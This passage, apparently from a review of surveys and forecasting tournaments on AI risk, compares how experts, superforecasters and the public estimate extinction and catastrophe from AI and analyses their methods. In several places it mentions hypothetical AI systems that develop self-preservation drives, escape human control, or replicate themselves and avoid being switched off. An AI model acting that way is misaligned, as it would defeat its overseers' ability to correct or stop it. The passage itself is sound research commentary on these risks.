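At the end of the survey, voters were more likely than experts to say that AI should progress more slowly, which fits their higher ratings of the risks. But the researchers compared only the groups' totals and did not check whether the individuals who gave the highest ratings also wanted to slow down. Their data are public, so someone else could check. AI researchers' views may have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned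 wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

### Do experts and the public combine their ratings differently?

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked a broader set of questions in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 things that AI might do within ten years, some good and some bad. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. Brauner and colleagues call this last rating "value", but it is an overall verdict, not a moral weight.

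These are the averages on a scale from −100 to 100:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall verdict | −4 | −20 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the differences within each group. The published test statistics imply that whether someone is an expert explains between 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in people's average ratings. The largest effect is on ratings of benefit.

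Brauner and colleagues then estimated how people's risk and benefit ratings relate to their overall verdict:

experts' verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public's verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

In these formulas, a given amount of perceived risk lowers the public's verdict almost twice as much as the experts'. Brauner and colleagues present this as a second disagreement, separate from the ratings. Their statistical test compared only the groups' starting points (−10.1 and −3.6), but judging by the printed standard errors, the difference in the weight given to risk is probably real too.

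That second disagreement has almost no effect on the average verdict, as a simple swap shows. We can put each group's average ratings into the other group's formula:

| | With the experts' ratings | With the public's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' formula | −4 | −20 |
| Public's formula | 0 | −20 |

If the experts had seen the same risks and benefits as the public, their formula would have produced the public's verdict of −20. The experts give risk less weight but start from a more negative baseline, and these two differences roughly cancel out. On this calculation, the whole gap in the average verdict comes from how the two groups rate the risks and benefits.

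Risk ratings mix likelihood with other judgements, so they don't show that the gap is entirely about beliefs. Experts gave AI "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 31, compared with 74 for AI "knows everything about me", presumably because they thought AI would almost certainly not destroy humanity.

The weights in the formulas don't reflect values alone either. Among the public, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts). Finucane and colleagues would expect this if people judged both by how much they like AI. When two ratings partly express the same feeling, a regression cannot reliably estimate how much each one matters to people.

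Some of the individual items show how far the verdict is from a moral weight:

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Verdict: experts | Verdict: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | −48 | −44 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | −78 | −40 |
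| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | −67 | −51 |

On average, the public judged the destruction of humanity to be no worse than loneliness, and experts judged it barely worse than a divided society. Few respondents can have meant this. The scale had only six steps, so anyone who gave a social problem the lowest rating could not rate extinction any lower. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative about AI destroying humanity, but their table shows the opposite, with experts at −81 and the public at −43. The expert average for each item comes from only about 25 people.

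The likelihood columns are more informative. Compared with experts, the public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity or escape control, but the two groups had almost the same expectations about social division and surveillance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that the public rated existential risks as more likely. Experts rated Brauner's 71 developments as more likely overall, partly because the list included good ones, such as better health.

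### Probabilities of extinction and ratings of concern

The best-known figures on what AI researchers expect come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024.

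In the main question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%. People in one profession who publish at the same conferences therefore disagree widely about this probability.

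This question comes close to measuring belief alone, but values can still influence the answer because respondents must decide how much lost power counts as "severe". The general version also has no deadline.

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the same survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, their even-chance date was 2098. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that these surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

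Only about 10% of the people invited in 2024 responded, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. Some of these staff give much higher figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews can't be used to correct the survey.

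In the 2023 edition, AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. It reports that at least a third of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for each scenario, and more than half did for AI spreading misinformation. Like Hooker's remark that misinformation is serious, these answers could reflect any of the three judgements. Comparing a person's concern about misinformation with the probability they gave for extinction doesn't help separate the judgements, because the two answers are about different events.

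The results show that people can expect similar outcomes and still reach different overall judgements. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought machines that could outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Another researcher could report the same 5% and conclude that nobody should build such machines.

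Questions about priorities combine even more judgements. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The students may have thought extinction less likely than the voters did, or thought it likely enough but doubted that governments could do much about it.

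### Should researchers ask AI experts for probabilities?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to surveys that ask experts for probabilities. They argue that this reveals little about how uncertain and divided the experts are, and gives them no other way to describe their concerns. They also criticise the 2023 AI Impacts survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for being run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk.

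Publishing a good paper on image recognition does not make someone good at predicting extinction, so the median survey answer is weak evidence about what will happen. It is better evidence about what researchers believe, and explaining why two of them rank risks differently requires knowing their beliefs, even if both are wrong.

The complaint that the survey left no room for other concerns is less convincing, because respondents could rate an "other" concern as well as the eleven listed scenarios. They still had to work mainly from a list somebody else had written.

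Grace had already defended the survey's methods in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite as a response. She points out that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. Across four wordings, the median was 5% three times and 10% once. This is a good reply to the objection that the result depends on one badly worded question, but it does not show that the researchers are good forecasters, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

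In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

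They present the low figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. The figure shows that few researchers name extinction first when nobody suggests it to them, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still worry most about fraud because it is hurting people now, and would then give the same answer as a colleague who thinks extinction is impossible.

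The figure also depends on how the researchers divided the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories make up about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. "Malicious use" could also include anything from fake reviews to a biological attack.

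One comparison in the survey connects worries to beliefs. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. It makes sense that people who don't expect AGI worry less about losing control of it. But about 95% of those who do expect it named something else, so this belief alone doesn't explain most of the pattern.

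Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). They may care more about discrimination, which would be a difference in values, or they may have seen more of it and so expect it to do more harm, which would be a difference in beliefs. Answers to this question cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers with the British public, using a 2023 government survey. Both groups chose the same three main harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more over benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers but 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, and 9% of researchers but 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits. As in Brauner's study, much of the overall disagreement about AI seems to come from different views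 of its benefits, which a ranking of risks would not show.

Experts are also more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which found that 40.9% of the scientists held this combination of views, compared with 21.2% of the public.

### Does familiarity with safety research explain the difference?

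Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how well they knew some technical terms. He found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can control, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

The largest differences were between safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 for "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and academics averaged 2.93. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

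Whether people can turn off a misbehaving AI is a factual question, so at least part of this disagreement is about beliefs. Beliefs about control were also correlated with policy preferences. The average score on the "turn off" statement was 3.4 among experts who wanted to build AGI soon, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. The beliefs could influence the preferences or the reverse, since someone eager to build AGI has a reason to believe it will be easy to control.

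Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which could explain some of the correlation.

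An experiment within the survey gives Field's explanation little support. He randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed, and he found no clear difference between the texts. The test was weak because the passage was short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so it doesn't rule out an effect from longer exposure to the arguments.

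Field's statement that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare "that we should care about" is closer to a moral question. Field says support was similar across groups, but his table shows averages of 4.29 for safety researchers, 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The difference could reflect different values, but it could equally mean that safety researchers think it more likely that an AI will be able to suffer.

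### Missing questions and missing disciplines

The surveys covered the three judgements very unevenly:

| Survey | Probability | Severity | Moral weight | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Percentage for each of 18 risks | Impact, without units | Not asked | Preferred pace of AI progress |
| Brauner and colleagues | Rating from "will not happen" to "will happen" | Mixed into personal risk | Not asked | Positive or negative |
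| AI Impacts, 2023 | Percentage for extinction or similar | Fixed by the event | Not asked | Concern about eleven scenarios |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Greatest worry; risks against benefits |
| Field | Agreement with related statements | Not asked | Not asked | When to build AGI |

None of these surveys measured both probability estimates and moral weights in the same respondents. Several show that two groups hold different beliefs, but none can show whether the groups' moral weights differ.

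Their published comparisons also don't compare computer scientists with lawyers, social scientists or ethicists, although people usually place the divide between concern about catastrophic harm and concern about everyday harm between those groups. Field grouped people by type of job. O'Donovan and colleagues had social scientists in their sample, but they compared answers by gender, employer and general attitudes to AI. Brauner and colleagues asked experts for their subdiscipline and made their data public, so others could compare fields, but with 119 experts, most of those comparisons would involve only a handful of people on each side.

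## How far apart are superforecasters and domain experts?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked superforecasters and domain experts the same precisely worded questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Unlike the surveys of AI experts, the tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and made them defend their estimates to people who disagreed.

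The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The full report lists 32 experts in AI, 12 in nuclear war, 12 in biological risk, 9 in climate and 15 generalists, which adds up to 80. Williams gives the same totals in one of the institute's posts. Rose Hadshar swaps them in another post, written with the institute, although her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

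### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate future biological dangers. The merged teams debated the questions again, and each member submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

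Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes for accuracy. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose Lena puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4%, and predicts that superforecasters will typically say 1% and experts 5%. When the tournament ends, the organisers can compare her 1% and 5% with what the two groups said, but they don't score her own forecast of 4%.

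The method assumes that if everyone is trying to work out the truth, knowing the truth helps predict what other careful people will say. It also avoids the problem with Ana's bet, because Lena can collect her prize whether or not the catastrophe happens. But she could score well just by knowing the other participants' opinions. And since her own 4% estimate earns her nothing directly, the score gives her little reason to exaggerate it or to think hard about it.

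### The AI forecasts

The tournament counted an event as an AI catastrophe if AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. It counted AI extinction as any outcome in which AI wiped out humanity or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these medians for the superforecasters and for the AI experts, about 30 of whom answered:

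| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The size of the gap depends on whether we measure it as a ratio or a difference. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but both figures are so small that they differ by only about 0.02 percentage points. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is only eight times as high, but the difference is 2.6 percentage points.

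The smallest estimates are the least trustworthy. When the organisers asked members of the public how likely extinction was, those who answered in odds ("1 in ___") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Superforecasters and experts have more practice with such numbers, so the format probably affected them less, but the organisers did not test this.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The two groups differ much less over whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. The ratio of the median probability of extinction by 2100 to that of catastrophe is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. This comparison is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

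In the teams' written summaries, the forecasters argued about facts. Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. One team pointed out that about 10,000 people are thought to live in uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilization, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that it might not need to hunt anyone. For example, a system built to stop metal from corroding might remove oxygen from the air without regard for living things.

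They also disagreed about whether AI would become powerful enough to do any of this. To test how much that mattered, the organisers asked participants after the tournament to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world just as profoundly. The median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among just over 20 AI experts. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so different expectations about the arrival of AGI seem to explain only a small part of the gap.

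When the organisers moved the deadline to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so some of the disagreement may be about timing. These comparisons are rough, because the later questions asked about extinction from any cause and did not define extinction.

### Nuclear war and pandemics

Domain experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for other disasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. For extinction through nuclear war by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.074% and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%. The experts' median is about seven times as high, nearly the same ratio as for AI, but the difference is only about half a percentage point.

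Superforecasters and domain experts also differ sevenfold over nuclear weapons, which suggests that their dispute extends beyond AI. Specialists in any field may worry more than generalists about the danger they study, and Saeri and colleagues suspected that this was true of their own panel.

Pandemics are harder to compare. The institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked them in a separate survey, with no debate. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, next to their figures for AI and nuclear war:

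| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war first when the threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, and AI first when it was extinction. Two surveys with different thresholds could therefore report opposite rankings from the same people. In the institute's later work on AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks, superforecasters and domain experts gave fairly similar forecasts.

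### How much do people within each group disagree?

Forecasts within the groups varied more than the medians suggest. Hadshar also reports the forecasts of the people in each group who best predicted what others would say. Among AI experts, the top fifth were five people, whose median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. At least three of the 29 experts therefore gave a lower probability than the typical superforecaster, while about half gave 3% or more.

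The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. The 16 with the highest reciprocal scores had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the 0.38% median for all superforecasters.

In both groups, people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to think catastrophe less likely. The lower forecasts might be better, but the scoring method could also explain the pattern. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. Assuming that others share an unusual view lowers a person's score, even if the view turns out to be right.

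Neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion. The institute started a separate project in 2023 to find out why.

### What the tournament isolates

Superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for the same event, with the same deadline and threshold. Nobody asked them how bad extinction would be compared with other harms. In the simple model, the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% is therefore a difference in stated probability, not in moral weights.

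The gap between superforecasters and domain experts is still a gap in the probabilities they state. A shift as large as the one Harris found with poisonous apples would be enough to account for all of it. The definition of catastrophe also allows for some variation in severity, though the extinction question allows for almost none.

The organisers came closest to asking about priorities when they surveyed participants before and after the tournament. They asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war than to AI.

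The two groups thus mostly agreed on where the next dollar should go even though their probabilities differed eightfold, which shows that a large gap in beliefs need not produce opposite priorities. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. That would be a judgement about current spending and tractability, not about whether a death from AI matters more than a death in a nuclear war.

Participants also chose only between existential risks. They could not give money to work on discrimination, fraud or surveillance, and the tournament did not rank such harms. A superforecaster who assigned most of the researchers to AI might have preferred to have all of them help people who are being harmed now.

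The two groups also do not correspond to the two sides of the public dispute. Superforecasters have forecast accurately on mostly short-range political and economic questions, and they are not AI ethicists. An "AI expert" could be anyone from a published machine-learning researcher to someone at a think tank. We therefore cannot infer from the tournament what probability a specialist in algorithmic discrimination would give to extinction.

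The organisers found experts through existential-risk organisations, university departments, company laboratories, blogs and Twitter, and then chose the applicants with the most expertise. Experts who found the subject far-fetched had little reason to sign up. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who work on existential risk. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

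### Who has been more accurate since?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

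| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts thought a gold-level performance was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected it not to happen. If it did happen, the experts' Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

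These results support the experts' view that AI would advance quickly. Faster progress in general would explain all four, so they are not independent successes. They also bear on only part of the dispute about extinction, because a superforecaster could accept that AGI will arrive sooner than expected and still think that killing eight billion people would be very hard.

Experts had also expected faster change in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate than those of superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may simply have expected more change in the technologies they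 knew best, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

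The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions, on topics such as hydrogen prices and test scores, and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100, including extinction, were all close to zero. The institute therefore could not use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to do.

Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think that people search more for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The pattern also fits an honest belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it passes some threshold of ability. People with that belief would make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

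More questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. Comparing a single "expert view" of AI with the superforecasters' view therefore leaves out a good deal of disagreement among the experts.

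The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of several harms, made in May and June 2026. For one question, the panel estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

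For this much smaller disaster, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. They are evidently willing to give AI harms a high probability, so their low estimates in 2022 may reflect doubts about very large disasters. The public was the least worried of the three groups, although in earlier surveys it had rated human extinction as more likely than experts had. Most forecasters who expected such an event had in mind errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks or military systems.

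The panel also forecast an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, almost the same event as in the tournament. This time the institute asked for separate probabilities for slow and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. It also asked how much money victims of cybercrime would report losing to the FBI, which recorded nearly $21 billion for 2025. The experts' medians were:

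| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Reported cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

In 2022, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any scenario. The panel's experts gave a lower figure even when assuming rapid progress. The earlier group may have taken rapid progress for granted, or the organisers may have recruited unusually worried people. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the gap with superforecasters has narrowed since 2022.

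In the table's last column, moving from slow to rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely but raises cybercrime losses by only about half. If two people accept these forecasts and share the same moral weights, but one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress, their priority ratios for catastrophe over cybercrime will differ by a factor of about three. Part of a dispute that seems to be about whether to prioritize future or present victims could therefore come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress.

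Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of how much AI will affect society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This does not necessarily mean they became more pessimistic. In the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), panellists associate rapid progress with benefits including a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from disease.

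## Why did forecasters and AI experts not converge after weeks of discussion?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI and asked them to work out why. Months of debate in the 2022 tournament had barely moved either side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a second account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

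The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

### Who took part and how far they moved

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

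The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The sceptics read essays on the dangers of AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
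|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, but the sceptics' arguments probably explain little of that drop. Six people in the group lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three cited regulation or how seriously people had begun to take AI risk in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A fourth had learned that they had overestimated how deadly early humans were to related species. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so the effect of the discussions is unclear.

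The organisers chose participants because their views were far apart, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not show how much superforecasters and AI experts disagree in general. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was only 3%. Neither group represented people who put everyday harm first. The sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity, but the organisers did not recruit them for their views on discrimination or fraud.

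### Did the two groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not taken in each other's arguments. Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, or that the experts had rarely talked to a thoughtful sceptic.

At the end of the project, participants named the three best arguments on each side. Both groups listed much the same sceptical arguments: extinction would take many steps, killing everyone is very hard, and the case for expecting it is mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on the best arguments for concern, including the speed of progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems safe goals and the pressure on companies to be careless.

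The sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted an important argument the concerned group had made, that humanity's survival would itself require many things to go right. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and the researchers accept that deeper understanding might take longer. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. Still, after this much reading and debate, simply not knowing the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain forecasts more than a hundred times apart.

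### What would change their minds by 2030?

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name events that would bring them closer together. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast of an existential catastrophe. The researchers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

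One of the strongest cruxes concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Blake, a sceptic, thought this had a 15% chance of happening. Yael, from the concerned group, thought it had a 31.5% chance. (Both names are aliases.) Their forecasts of catastrophe were:

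| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. If a forecast moves from p to q, the information gained is:

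information = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

In base-10 logarithms, Yael gains 0.0066 if testers find the abilities and 0.0016 if they don't. Her average gain, weighted by the probability she gives each answer, is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to her, so the crux provides about 1.4% of what she could learn. For Blake, whose forecast hardly moves, the share is about 0.01%.

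A question has no value of information if neither answer would change the forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, records that Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve would still have said 3% if AI had played a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack had killed or injured a hundred people.

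The value of discrimination measures how much closer the answer would bring two people. It starts from a score for their disagreement. If their forecasts are a and b, the score works out as:

disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

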